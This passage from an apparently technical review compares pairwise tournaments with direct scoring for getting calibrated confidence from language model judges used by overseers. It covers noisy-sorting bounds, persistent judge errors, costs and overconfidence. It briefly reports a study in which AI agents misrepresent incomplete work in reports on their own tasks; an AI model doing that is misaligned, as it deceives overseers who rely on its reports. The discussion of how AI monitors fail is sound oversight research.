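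If a comparison costs c times as much as a score, comparing beats scoring when s is above √(2c). If a comparison costs twice as much, s must exceed 2, and the comparisons in the example must be right about 64% of the time instead of 60%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent across judgments, that any bias in the scores is the same for every item, and that the comparisons are spread evenly. When items differ widely in quality, comparisons are less informative because their results are more predictable. A comparison between items 2 rating points apart carries only 42% as much information as one between equals, and at 3 points apart it carries 18%. Poorly chosen pairs can also increase the error. If the items form two groups, with many comparisons inside each group but only one pair linking them, Shah and colleagues' bound on the total squared error grows with d³ instead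 of d².

Finally, the calculation leaves out the overall level, about which scores carry some information and ratings carry none.

### When scores beat rankings

Researchers often prefer rankings to scores because people use rating scales differently. One reviewer's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4. But Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that scores can be more useful than their order alone, even if we know nothing about how each reviewer uses the scale.

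In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives higher scores to better items but may otherwise distort the scale in any way, even one chosen by an adversary. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there are no rankings, and a method that relies on them can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score doesn't reliably help. If one reviewer's scores always lie between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2, this method always picks the second reviewer's item and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing in every case.

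A rule that includes some randomness can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the items' true values are 0.8 and 0.3, the first reviewer reports true values, and the second adds 1. If the second reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The gap is 0.5, and the rule makes the right choice 33% of the time. If the second reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap is now 1.5, and the rule is right 80% of the time. The average is 57%. The rule works because the gap favours the generous reviewer's item more strongly when that item really is better.

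Wang and Shah extend the result to longer rankings, where each reviewer scores a pair of items. If every true order is equally likely at the outset, their method is more likely to recover the whole order than any method that uses only the rankings.

In a simulation of the two-item case with one generous reviewer, the rule reduced the error rate only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. When both reviewers used the scale perfectly, the rule was wrong about 38% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right.

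The theorem doesn't contradict the Mechanical Turk results, because it assumes that rankings are derived from the scores. Wang and Shah have in mind careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, and say this assumption may fail in quick online tasks, where people's scores may not match the rankings they would give. The theorem does show that ignoring the size of a difference can lose useful information even when scales are unreliable.

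### Asking how much more likely

One way to keep the size of the difference is to ask for it during the comparison. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, Por and Budescu (2017) asked people which of two outcomes was more likely and by how much. Each outcome combined events, such as a sunny day and a rise in the stock market.

The answers form a table of ratios, and the geometric mean of each row gives the relative probability of one outcome. Suppose someone says that A is twice as likely as B and six times as likely as C, and that B is twice as likely as C. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since the first two imply that B is three times as likely as C, but the averaging spreads the inconsistency over all three outcomes. The row for A contains 1, 2 and 6, whose geometric mean is the cube root of 12, about 2.29. The means for B and C are 1 and about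 0.44. If exactly one of the three outcomes must happen, dividing each mean by their total gives probabilities of 61%, 27% and 12%.

Por and Budescu ran one study in which people judged real events and another in which they learned the frequencies of hypothetical ones. In both, probabilities derived from ratios were significantly more accurate than direct estimates. *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (Por, 2013) reports four studies in which direct estimates were generally the least accurate and least consistent of several methods. In the last study, people with weaker number skills gave more accurate judgments through pairwise comparison than directly.

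These studies come closest to answering whether comparisons yield better probabilities, but they only partly support tournaments. People gave ratios, not just winners, and a judge that is bad at stating probabilities may be just as bad at stating ratios. The outcomes also formed complete sets, with probabilities adding up to 1, so the ratios could be converted to probabilities without labels.

### Comparative judgement in schools

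School assessment has the longest practical experience with tournaments of this kind. In comparative judgement, examiners choose the better of two pieces of work instead of marking each one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a rating for each piece. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, gives the usual reason for this method, which is that examiners' personal standards cancel out. A strict examiner and a lenient one can agree on which of two essays is better even if they disagree about whether the essays are good.

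Comparing essays of very different quality gives little information, so some systems choose pairs adaptively, matching work with similar results so far. An early project that Kimbell describes used this method on 357 portfolios of design work. After four Swiss-system rounds, the software mostly picked pairs in which it estimated the better portfolio's odds of winning at about 2 to 1. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible ones, and the project reported a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

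The statistic behind these figures, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in the ratings is real:

reliability = (V − E) / V

V is the variance of the ratings and E is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio project, the ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the reliability was about (9 − 0.45) / 9, or 0.95.

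Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this number substantially, to above 0.8 even when the results are random. If a judge decides by tossing a coin, half of the essays have a win after the first round and half have a loss. If winners then meet only winners and losers meet only losers, the first round remains the only evidence about how the two groups compare, and all of it favours the winners. The model therefore estimates a large difference in quality, which raises V and makes the reliability look excellent. With random pairing, some first-round losers would soon beat winners, and the estimates for the two groups would move closer together. Real systems mix the groups more than this, so the inflation is smaller.

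Results with real examiners agree with the simulations. In one experiment, examiners compared 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs. But Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, checked both sets of ratings against the pupils' other English results and found that the ratings from random pairs predicted those results better. Kimbell describes two teams of judges who ranked the same essays adaptively. The reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64.

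The dispute ended in partial agreement. According to Kimbell, the developers accepted that their software had inflated the statistic. Their solution was to run at least 15 rounds and pair pieces of work at least 1.5 rating points apart, a gap at which the better piece has about an 82% chance of winning under the model. Bramley agreed that this would remove the inflation under realistic conditions, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

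Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed data from 101 sessions and found the same pattern, with an average reliability of 0.92 in adaptive sessions and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons per item. They found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and advise aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item based on simulations, partly because estimates of the spread between items are too high when there are few comparisons.

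Benton and Gallacher also tested whether comparing makes examiners more accurate. Seventeen other examiners had given ordinary marks to the same 150 essays. Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison in the random version with an artificial one, in which the winner was the essay that one of these examiners had given the higher mark. They then fitted the same kind of model, and the artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real ones did.

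For these examiners, then, the original objection was right, and comparisons added no information beyond what was in the marks. The real comparisons did better than single marks because each essay was judged more times and the model corrected for strictness. A comparison also took only 3.5 minutes on average, against an estimated 7 minutes to mark one essay. This makes c 0.5 and lowers the break-even noise from 1.4 to 1, so comparing can be the better choice even if it isn't much more accurate.

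Practice may explain the contrast with Mechanical Turk. Examiners have a marking scheme and experience using it, while few people have estimated the frequency of a piano note. None of these experiments varied experience while keeping the task the same, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Which results carry over to language models

The mathematics applies to any judge that meets its assumptions, but the noise levels were measured in people. Their error rates of 17% and 46% on city distances don't show that a language model will also compare better than it scores. An overseer has to measure both error rates for the particular judge and task, which Shah and colleagues recommend doing with a few items whose true values are known.

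The time people save by comparing probably doesn't carry over to language models either. A person who compares two essays can skip the slow work of deciding on a mark. But a language model has to process both answers, so when the answers make up most of the prompt, a comparison takes up to about twice as much compute as scoring one answer.

When people judge, comparing also removes differences between strict and lenient examiners. This advantage largely disappears with a single model as judge, because uniform leniency doesn't change the order of its scores. The advantage returns if several models share the judging or if one model's standard shifts between calls.

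The loss of information through ties does carry over. Averaging cannot order answers that always get the same score, as most did in Yagubyan's experiment.

The assumption that errors are independent is the most doubtful one for language models. Different people make partly different mistakes, but one model may repeat the same mistake every time. Suppose each score has a persistent error and a random error, each with variance 1. A single score then has a total error variance of 2, the average of 16 scores has about 1.06, and averaging more scores can't bring it below 1.

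A tournament can do better here if the persistent errors depend on which answers are paired. Comparing an answer with 16 different opponents gives 16 different prompts, so errors that depend on the opponent will partly cancel, but errors that come from the answer will remain. For example, if a judge favours a confident tone, a confident wrong answer will have an unfair advantage against every opponent. Its rating will be too high, and the tournament's reliability statistic will still look good because the judge is consistent. Comparing the ratings with a different model's can reveal some of these errors, but finding the errors both models share requires labelled answers.

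## How many comparisons a reliable ranking needs

Computer scientists study this question as "noisy sorting", the problem of putting n items in order when any comparison may be wrong. The simplest version assumes that every comparison has the same probability p of being wrong and that errors are independent, so repeating a comparison gives new evidence. Neither assumption fits language model judges well, but the simple version has an exact answer, and relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows how each affects the number of comparisons needed.

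### The cost of a perfect order

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that getting the whole order right, with a chance of failure that vanishes as n grows, takes about

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n × log₂ n

comparisons, where

I(p) = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

They give a method that achieves this number and show that no method can do better.

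I(p) is the information in one verdict, in bits. It is 1 for a judge that is never wrong, 0.53 for a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, and 0 for a judge that guesses at random. The first term in the formula is the number of verdicts needed to find roughly where each item belongs. Singling out one of the n! possible orders takes about n × log₂ n bits, so a judge that supplies I(p) bits per verdict has to give at least n × log₂ n / I(p) verdicts.

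The second term is the number of comparisons needed to put neighbours in the right order. A perfect ranking needs all n − 1 neighbouring pairs to be right, so the chance of error in each pair has to fall to about 1/n. Each verdict multiplies the odds of the order it supports by (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.1, that factor is 9, and a lead of three verdicts gives more than 99% certainty after fewer than four comparisons on average. If p is 0.4, the factor is only 1.5, and the same certainty takes a lead of 12 verdicts and about 60 comparisons. The two terms are added because comparisons between close neighbours reveal little about the overall order.

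For 100 items, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Chance that a comparison is wrong | Bits per comparison | Finding rough positions | Settling neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,250 | 260 | 1,510 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2,390 | 550 | 2,940 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 5,600 | 1,360 | 6,960 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 22,870 | 5,680 | 28,550 |

These are leading-order figures. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists, and the smaller terms it omits can matter for 100 items. For example, n × log₂ n is 664, but singling out one order of 100 items takes only 525 bits of information. The scaling is more reliable than the individual figures. The number of comparisons needed roughly quadruples when the judge's lead over chance halves, from 20 percentage points at p = 0.3 to 10 at p = 0.4.

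Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, show why repeating every comparison in an ordinary sorting method a fixed number of times isn't enough for a reliable ranking. If each comparison has a probability p = 0.1 of being wrong, the majority of three repeats is still wrong 2.8% of the time. Merge sort, a standard method, makes about 550 comparisons for 100 items, so we would expect about 15 wrong verdicts, and more for longer lists. Efficient methods stop early on clear pairs and use the saved comparisons on the others.

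Easier tasks need far fewer comparisons than a full sort. According to *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n for finding the best of n items, and with log n for placing one new item in a sorted list. An overseer who already has a sorted list of labelled anchor items could use the second result to rate new answers one at a time. By Gu and Xu's formula for this task, placing an answer among 100 anchors with 95% reliability takes about 15 comparisons if p is 0.1 and about 71 if p is 0.3.

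### Near-ties dominate the bill

Real comparisons are not all equally hard. A judge may almost always prefer a sound proof to nonsense, but choose between two similar proofs almost at random. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, allow every pair to have its own error rate. They define an item's gap, Δ, as the judge's lead over 50% on the hardest comparison between that item and one of its neighbours. Under mild conditions, the number of comparisons needed for an exact order is at least a constant times

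the sum over all items of (1/Δ²) × log(n/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. (A second term, which grows very slowly as the gaps shrink, adds a little more.)

Because the gap is squared, near-ties take far more comparisons to resolve. An item that beats its closest rival 90% of the time has a gap of 0.4 and adds 6.25 to the sum of 1/Δ². An item that wins only 51% of the time has a gap of 0.01 and adds 10,000. In a list of 100 items where two are nearly tied like this and the other 98 have gaps of 0.4, the two near-tied items account for 97% of the sum.

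Near-ties are normal in a real pool. Suppose that 100 answers have Bradley-Terry ratings spread evenly over 6 points, so that the best answer beats the worst 99.8% of the time. Neighbours then differ by 0.06 points, and the better one wins 51.5% of the time. The sum of 1/Δ² is about 436,000, before multiplying by the logarithm and the constant. Ordering nearly equal answers isn't worth paying for that many calls, and if two answers are both flawless, they have no correct order.

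### When asking again doesn't help

At p = 0.3, sorting 100 items takes about 7,000 comparisons, but 100 items form only 4,950 pairs. The judge would therefore have to compare some pairs more than once, with independent errors each time. If its errors are persistent, meaning that it repeats the same wrong verdict whenever it compares the same pair, the extra calls are useless.

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies the case where each pair has a single verdict, which is right with a probability above one half and never changes. Errors on different pairs are independent. Nobody can recover the exact order under these conditions, because the only direct evidence about which of two neighbouring items is better is one unreliable verdict, and comparisons with other items add almost nothing.

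The order that contradicts the fewest verdicts is nevertheless close to the true one. With high probability, no item ends up further from its true place than a constant multiple of log n, and the distances of all items add up to a constant multiple of n, so the average distance doesn't grow with the length of the list. Large displacements are unlikely because they require many wrong verdicts at once. Suppose that 20% of verdicts are wrong. An item swaps places with its neighbour if one verdict is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. To move past five others without contradicting more verdicts, it needs at least three of five verdicts to be wrong, which has a 6% chance. To move past 30 others, it needs at least 15 wrong verdicts, which has about a 0.02% chance.

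Braverman and Mossel also showed that about n × log n well-chosen comparisons are enough, with a constant that depends on the error rate, but their method was far too slow to run. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast method with the same guarantees when fewer than a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. It also proves that no method can improve on these guarantees by more than a constant factor, so this residual disorder comes from the judge's errors, not the sorting.

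An overseer will often choose the pairs at random. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how good the order can be after N random comparisons, if the better item wins each one with probability at least 1/2 + λ. The number of pairs left in the wrong order is proportional to

n³ / (N × λ²)

until it reaches the n² or so that a random order would give. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the number of misordered pairs, and halving the judge's lead over chance quadruples it. The same rate holds whether or not the random draw can pick a pair twice. Persistent errors therefore cost very little as long as most comparisons involve new pairs. Random pairing does have a price, since matching the accuracy of Braverman and Mossel's order takes on the order of n² random comparisons instead of n × log n chosen ones.

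### Do judges repeat their mistakes?

Measurements on current models suggest that judges are much closer to the persistent case than to the independent one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same comparisons ten times on two collections of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The verdict changed at least once on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 13.5% of the AlpacaEval ones. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which corresponds to two or three of the ten runs differing from the majority.

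These figures imply a rough limit on how much repetition can help. A majority vote over ten runs changes a single verdict only when that verdict was in the minority, which happens on about 3 or 4% of all comparisons. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, voting would reduce its error rate only to about 16%, even if the majority were right whenever the runs disagreed.

Yagubyan found more variation between the runs of two older and smaller judges, which compared pairs of deliberately similar responses. On average, 13.6% of the 50 verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a few near-ties accounted for most of the variation. Eleven votes were enough, on average, to recover the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. But that majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often, and it may be wrong.

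A judge resembles the persistent case only if its stable verdicts also include errors. The best recent evidence of this comes from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), which tested five judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. Each judge evaluated a subset of 500 comparisons three times and gave the same verdict all three times in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. Agreement with the human votes was nevertheless low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The most repeatable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, never changed a verdict in this test, and its kappa was 0.30.

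A single user's vote is unreliable, so the low kappa partly reflects disagreement among people. Averages over many votes are more trustworthy. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models for which voters had a clear preference and tested whether up to 100 verdicts from a judge would show the same preference. Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. The other three judges failed on many pairs at every sample size, from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 70% for GPT-6 Luna. Each verdict concerned a different prompt, so these judges had a preference that was consistent across prompts and differed from people's.

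Braverman and Mossel's guarantees require errors on different pairs to be independent. If a judge overrates an answer against every opponent, the errors are not independent, and the answer can end up arbitrarily far from its true place in the ranking. The guarantees also assume a single true order behind the verdicts, which is doubtful when the judge's preferences form cycles.

Using different judges helps only partly, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open-weight models judge 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set that marks one response in each pair as better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. At that correlation, the average vote of ten judges is as noisy as the average vote of about 3.5 independent judges, from 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206). Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error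 correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so a panel should at least contain different models.

Direct judgments also rarely change when repeated. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of 774 reports by AI agents on their own work admitted, omitted or misrepresented the fact that the work was incomplete. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. Repeating a direct question is therefore also a poor use of calls, at least for verdicts like these, and a dangerous way to measure confidence. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which methods that treat consistency as a sign of correctness did worse than chance on errors that a model makes consistently.

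None of these studies repeats comparisons on pairs with known correct answers, so the share of wrong verdicts that persist when a comparison is repeated is unknown. An overseer can measure it by asking the judge about each of a few dozen labelled pairs several times and counting how many of the wrong verdicts recur.

### Fewer rounds, more comparisons

The sorting methods that need the fewest comparisons choose each pair based on earlier results, which makes them slow. If a call takes ten seconds, 1,500 calls in sequence take more than four hours. Calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time in a single round, so the waiting time depends on the number of rounds rather than the number of calls.

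Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, calculated how limiting the number of rounds increases the number of comparisons needed, assuming each comparison is right two times out of three and errors are independent. A full sort takes on the order of n² × log n comparisons in one round and n^1.5 × log n in two. For 100 items, n² is 10,000 and n^1.5 is 1,000, so adding a second round greatly reduces the number needed. With only one round, nobody knows in advance which items will be neighbours in the ranking, so the only way to be sure of comparing all the neighbours is to compare every pair.

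Finding the set of the k best items, without ranking them, takes on the order of n² comparisons in one round or n^(4/3) in two. For 100 items, n^(4/3) is about 460, though the true number of comparisons is some multiple of that, as with the other figures here.

Braverman and colleagues' methods rely on pivots, items that are compared with every other item in a round. The results divide the remaining items into groups, and the next round compares only items within the same group. Labelled anchor items could serve as pivots, and the second round could then concentrate on the groups where correct and incorrect anchors are mixed.

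### Why confidence needs less than a full order

An overseer who wants to know how likely each answer is to be correct doesn't need a perfect ranking. AUROC counts only pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so reordering the correct answers among themselves, or the incorrect ones, doesn't change it.

A ranking that places 50 correct answers above 50 incorrect ones has an AUROC of 1. Shuffling the top 40 answers among themselves, then the middle 20, then the bottom 40 destroys most of the ranking's detail, but only the middle group mixes correct and incorrect answers. That group has 10 of each, so it contains 100 of the list's 2,500 correct-incorrect pairs. Shuffling puts about half of those 100 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers AUROC to about 0.98.

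Dividing 100 answers into these three groups takes about 145 bits of information, compared with 525 for a complete order. With a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the minimum is then about 270 comparisons instead of 990. (These are lower limits, based only on the information in each verdict, and a practical method will need more.)

Mao and colleagues' formula supports the same conclusion for larger pools. The number of misordered pairs is proportional to n³ / (N × λ²), and the total number of pairs grows with n², so the share of pairs in the wrong order is proportional to n / (N × λ²). This share stays the same if N grows in proportion to n, so a pool of 10,000 answers needs about as many comparisons per answer as a pool of 100 to order the same share of pairs correctly. A perfect order would require more comparisons per answer as the pool grows.

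Local disorder also has little effect on the probabilities. If 100 ratings are spread evenly over 6 points, an answer ranked five places too high has a rating about 0.3 too high. On a calibration curve with a slope of b = 1.2, like those used earlier to turn ratings into probabilities, that error changes the answer's probability by at most 9 percentage points, and by much less when the probability is near 0 or 1.

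Ranking errors matter most near the cutoff between the answers an overseer accepts and the ones they check. Extra comparisons are most useful there, and spreading them evenly wastes many on answers that are clearly above or below the cutoff. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) makes this argument for search engines, where only the first few results matter. With a fixed number of calls, methods that focused on documents whose order was still uncertain ranked the top results better than ordinary sorting, which treats every comparison as equally informative.

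### Schedules made for language models

Several methods adapt these ideas to language model judges. PairS, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, is based on merge sort. It sorts short lists first and then merges them in pairs. To merge two lists, the judge repeatedly compares the top remaining item of each, and the winner moves to the merged list. Sorting 16 items this way takes at most 49 comparisons, while a round robin takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

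Merge sort treats every verdict as correct, so one mistake can send an item far from its place. A second version of PairS reduces this risk by using the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. When the judge is nearly undecided, the method continues with both possible orders. At the end, it chooses the order whose neighbouring pairs have the highest combined probability. This version uses more comparisons than plain merge sort.

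Liu and colleagues tested PairS on sets of 16 summaries of the same news article that people had also rated. Because plain merge sort chooses which pairs to compare, it needed only about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings from random pairs to agree equally well with the human ratings. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, the rank correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for direct scores.

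The advantage mostly disappeared for factual consistency. GPT-4-turbo's correlation was 0.47 with PairS and 0.46 with direct scores, and a smaller judge, Mistral 7B, did worse with PairS (0.30 against 0.37). Liu and colleagues point out that people had given 86.7% of these summaries the top score. Most pairs were therefore near-ties, which left little real order to recover by sorting. An overseer will have a similar problem if most of the answers in the pool are correct.

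For large pools, PairS sorts a sample and then places every other item in it by binary search, comparing the item with the middle of the sample, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. With a sample of 100, this takes about seven comparisons per item. For a collection of 1,056 stories, placing the 956 outside the sample takes about 6,700 comparisons, while a round robin would need 557,040. But a single wrong comparison misplaces an item, and if each is wrong 10% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Most misplacements should be small, because the first comparisons usually involve items far apart and are easier than the last ones. PairS also produces an order without distances between items, which suits isotonic regression better than Platt scaling.

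Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, choose pairs by uncertainty instead. After each comparison, they update every item's estimated rating and the uncertainty around it. They then pick the pair most likely to be in the wrong order. If item i currently has the higher rating, the probability that j is really better is

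P(wrong order) = Φ(−(r_i − r_j) / s)

where s is the standard error of the difference between the two ratings, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. For ratings 0.5 apart with a standard error of 0.5, the probability is 16%. For ratings 2 apart with a standard error of 1, it is 2%, so the first pair is the better choice although its difference is known more precisely.

When two small judges compared the same kind of summaries on consistency, fluency and relevance, it took between 14 and 35 comparisons to reach 90% of the rank correlation that all 240 would give. An earlier method, which chose whichever pair would most reduce the overall uncertainty, needed between 24 and 71. These savings are large, but the target was modest, because with one of the judges, Flan-T5, even the full set of comparisons had an average correlation with human ratings of only 0.42.

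Adaptive pairing can lose its advantage when pairs are chosen in large batches. When Fathullah and Gales ranked the 1,056 stories and selected 100 or 400 pairs at a time, the earlier method did worse than random pairing because the pairs in each batch were too similar. Their own method was less affected. Adaptive pairing can also make rankings look more reliable than they are, as it did in school assessment, so its uncertainty estimates still need to be checked against labelled answers.

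*BOSS* (2026) works within a token limit. It first samples answers to a question, then uses the remaining tokens to compare the most promising ones. It puts each pair in random order, repeats the comparison several times if the limit allows, and takes a majority vote. The random order can cancel some position bias, but beyond that the repeats probably add little, because a judge seldom changes its verdict.

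### What it costs compared with asking directly

Sorting algorithms are judged in theory by how many comparisons they make, but an overseer pays for calls and tokens. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) recommends counting calls to the model, since software can batch several comparisons or reuse a stored verdict. This can change which sorting method is cheapest. For example, comparing 99 items with one pivot takes 99 comparisons, the same as a knockout among 100 items, but all of them can run in a single batch.

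The table shows the cost of judging 100 answers, assuming each answer and its question together are 1,000 tokens long. Each comparison then has 2,000 tokens of input. The table excludes instructions and the judge's output.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct elicitation, once per answer | 100 | 0.1 million |
| Direct elicitation, ten times per answer | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Swiss tournament, seven rounds | 350 | 0.7 million |
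| Random pairs, ten comparisons per answer | 500 | 1 million |
| The same pairs in both orders | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Complete order, if 10% of verdicts are wrong | 1,510 | 3 million |
| Every pair once | 4,950 | 9.9 million |

Kinnear and colleagues found that ten comparisons per answer are generally enough for human judges. A tournament of that size takes ten times as much compute as asking once about each answer, which is hard to justify for tasks where direct elicitation already separates correct from incorrect answers well.

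The ratio is smaller if the judge reasons at length before its verdict. If it writes 2,000 tokens each time, a direct question uses 3,000 tokens in total and a comparison uses 4,000, which is 1.33 times as many instead of twice as many. By the approximate rule given earlier, comparing then becomes worthwhile when the noise in a score exceeds 1.6 rating points, instead of 2. The same tournament would use 2 million tokens, between six and seven times the 0.3 million used by scoring each item once.

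Showing every pair in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, doubles the number of calls. Fathullah and Gales' results suggest that this isn't always worthwhile. When Flan-T5 judged coherence, their method reached the 90% mark after about 28 comparisons in a single order, or 20 in both orders, which took 40 calls. As an alternative, they estimate a "home advantage" for the favoured position from the verdicts, which needs no extra calls.

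Direct elicitation can also be made more efficient by asking about some answers more often than others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated two judges repeatedly scoring 100 responses, to count how many would reliably get the top score. Concentrating the calls on uncertain responses gave the same accuracy with 81 to 88% fewer calls. Comparing a carefully scheduled tournament with evenly repeated direct questions would therefore unfairly favour the tournament.

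An overseer can also split the budget between the two methods. Fathullah and Gales added one direct score per item to their comparisons, which raised Flan-T5's average correlation with human ratings slightly, from 0.423 to 0.432. The overseer could instead get direct scores for all 100 answers first, then run comparisons only among those that received the same score or lie near the threshold for review. If 30 answers fall into that group, comparing each one ten times adds 150 calls, for a total of 250 calls and 0.4 million input tokens.

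Direct elicitation can also vary its prompts, as a tournament does by changing opponents. Yagubyan found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Averaging direct probabilities over ten differently worded prompts is therefore a stronger alternative to a tournament than asking the same question ten times, and it uses the same number of input tokens as ten comparisons per answer.

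## How well language model judges state probabilities when asked directly

The simplest alternative to a tournament is to ask the judge how likely an answer is to be correct. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with early evidence that language models can state calibrated confidence if prompted well. They also cite Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023), among others, for showing that this can work when researchers see only a model's text. Later tests, including several on judges, have had more mixed results.

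### Four ways to get a confidence score

Strictly speaking, direct elicitation means asking the judge to state a number. Three other methods also avoid a tournament, but they need different amounts of compute and different kinds of access to the model.

- For stated confidence, the prompt asks for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This takes one call and works with any model.
- Token probabilities come from the model's choice of its next word. If the judge must reply "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, its confidence in "yes" is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. This also takes one call, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities.
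- Agreement among samples is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict. It works with any model but multiplies the cost. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs and got the best calibration with ten.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its verdict is right. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a call, but it needs access to the model's internals and labelled verdicts for training.

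Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a judge reasons in writing first. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the model is very likely to write C next. The probability then mainly shows that the verdict follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.12 for the judge's stated probabilities.

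Measuring confidence by agreement among samples has a different weakness, because judges often repeat the same mistake across samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, are well calibrated when confidence is measured this way. But most judges are assistants, and their calibration varies.

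### Overconfident judges

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and the other subtly wrong. Each judge chose a response and stated its confidence. The researchers also measured agreement among ten samples and, for some models, token probabilities. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for five of the judges.

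| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |

Sampling ten times made calibration much worse for Claude Sonnet 4 and the two GPT models, probably because they kept giving the same wrong verdicts. It helped DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because its long reasoning varies more between runs.

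The results for the weakest judges are harder to trust. Guessing would be right half the time, but six of the 14 judges did worse than that, and Mistral-Nemo chose the correct response only 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this. If the scoring counted unusable replies as errors, it would exaggerate these judges' overconfidence.

GPT-4.1's scores show why overconfidence alone doesn't justify a tournament. On 133 pairs, its confidence was within 10 points of one end of the scale, almost certainly the top, and it was right on 111 (83%). On another 127 pairs, its confidence was 10 to 15 points from that end, and it was right on only 69 (54%). GPT-4.1 was overconfident in both groups, but it was much more accurate when its confidence was higher. An overseer with labels could therefore recalibrate the scores to about 83% and 54% without any more comparisons.

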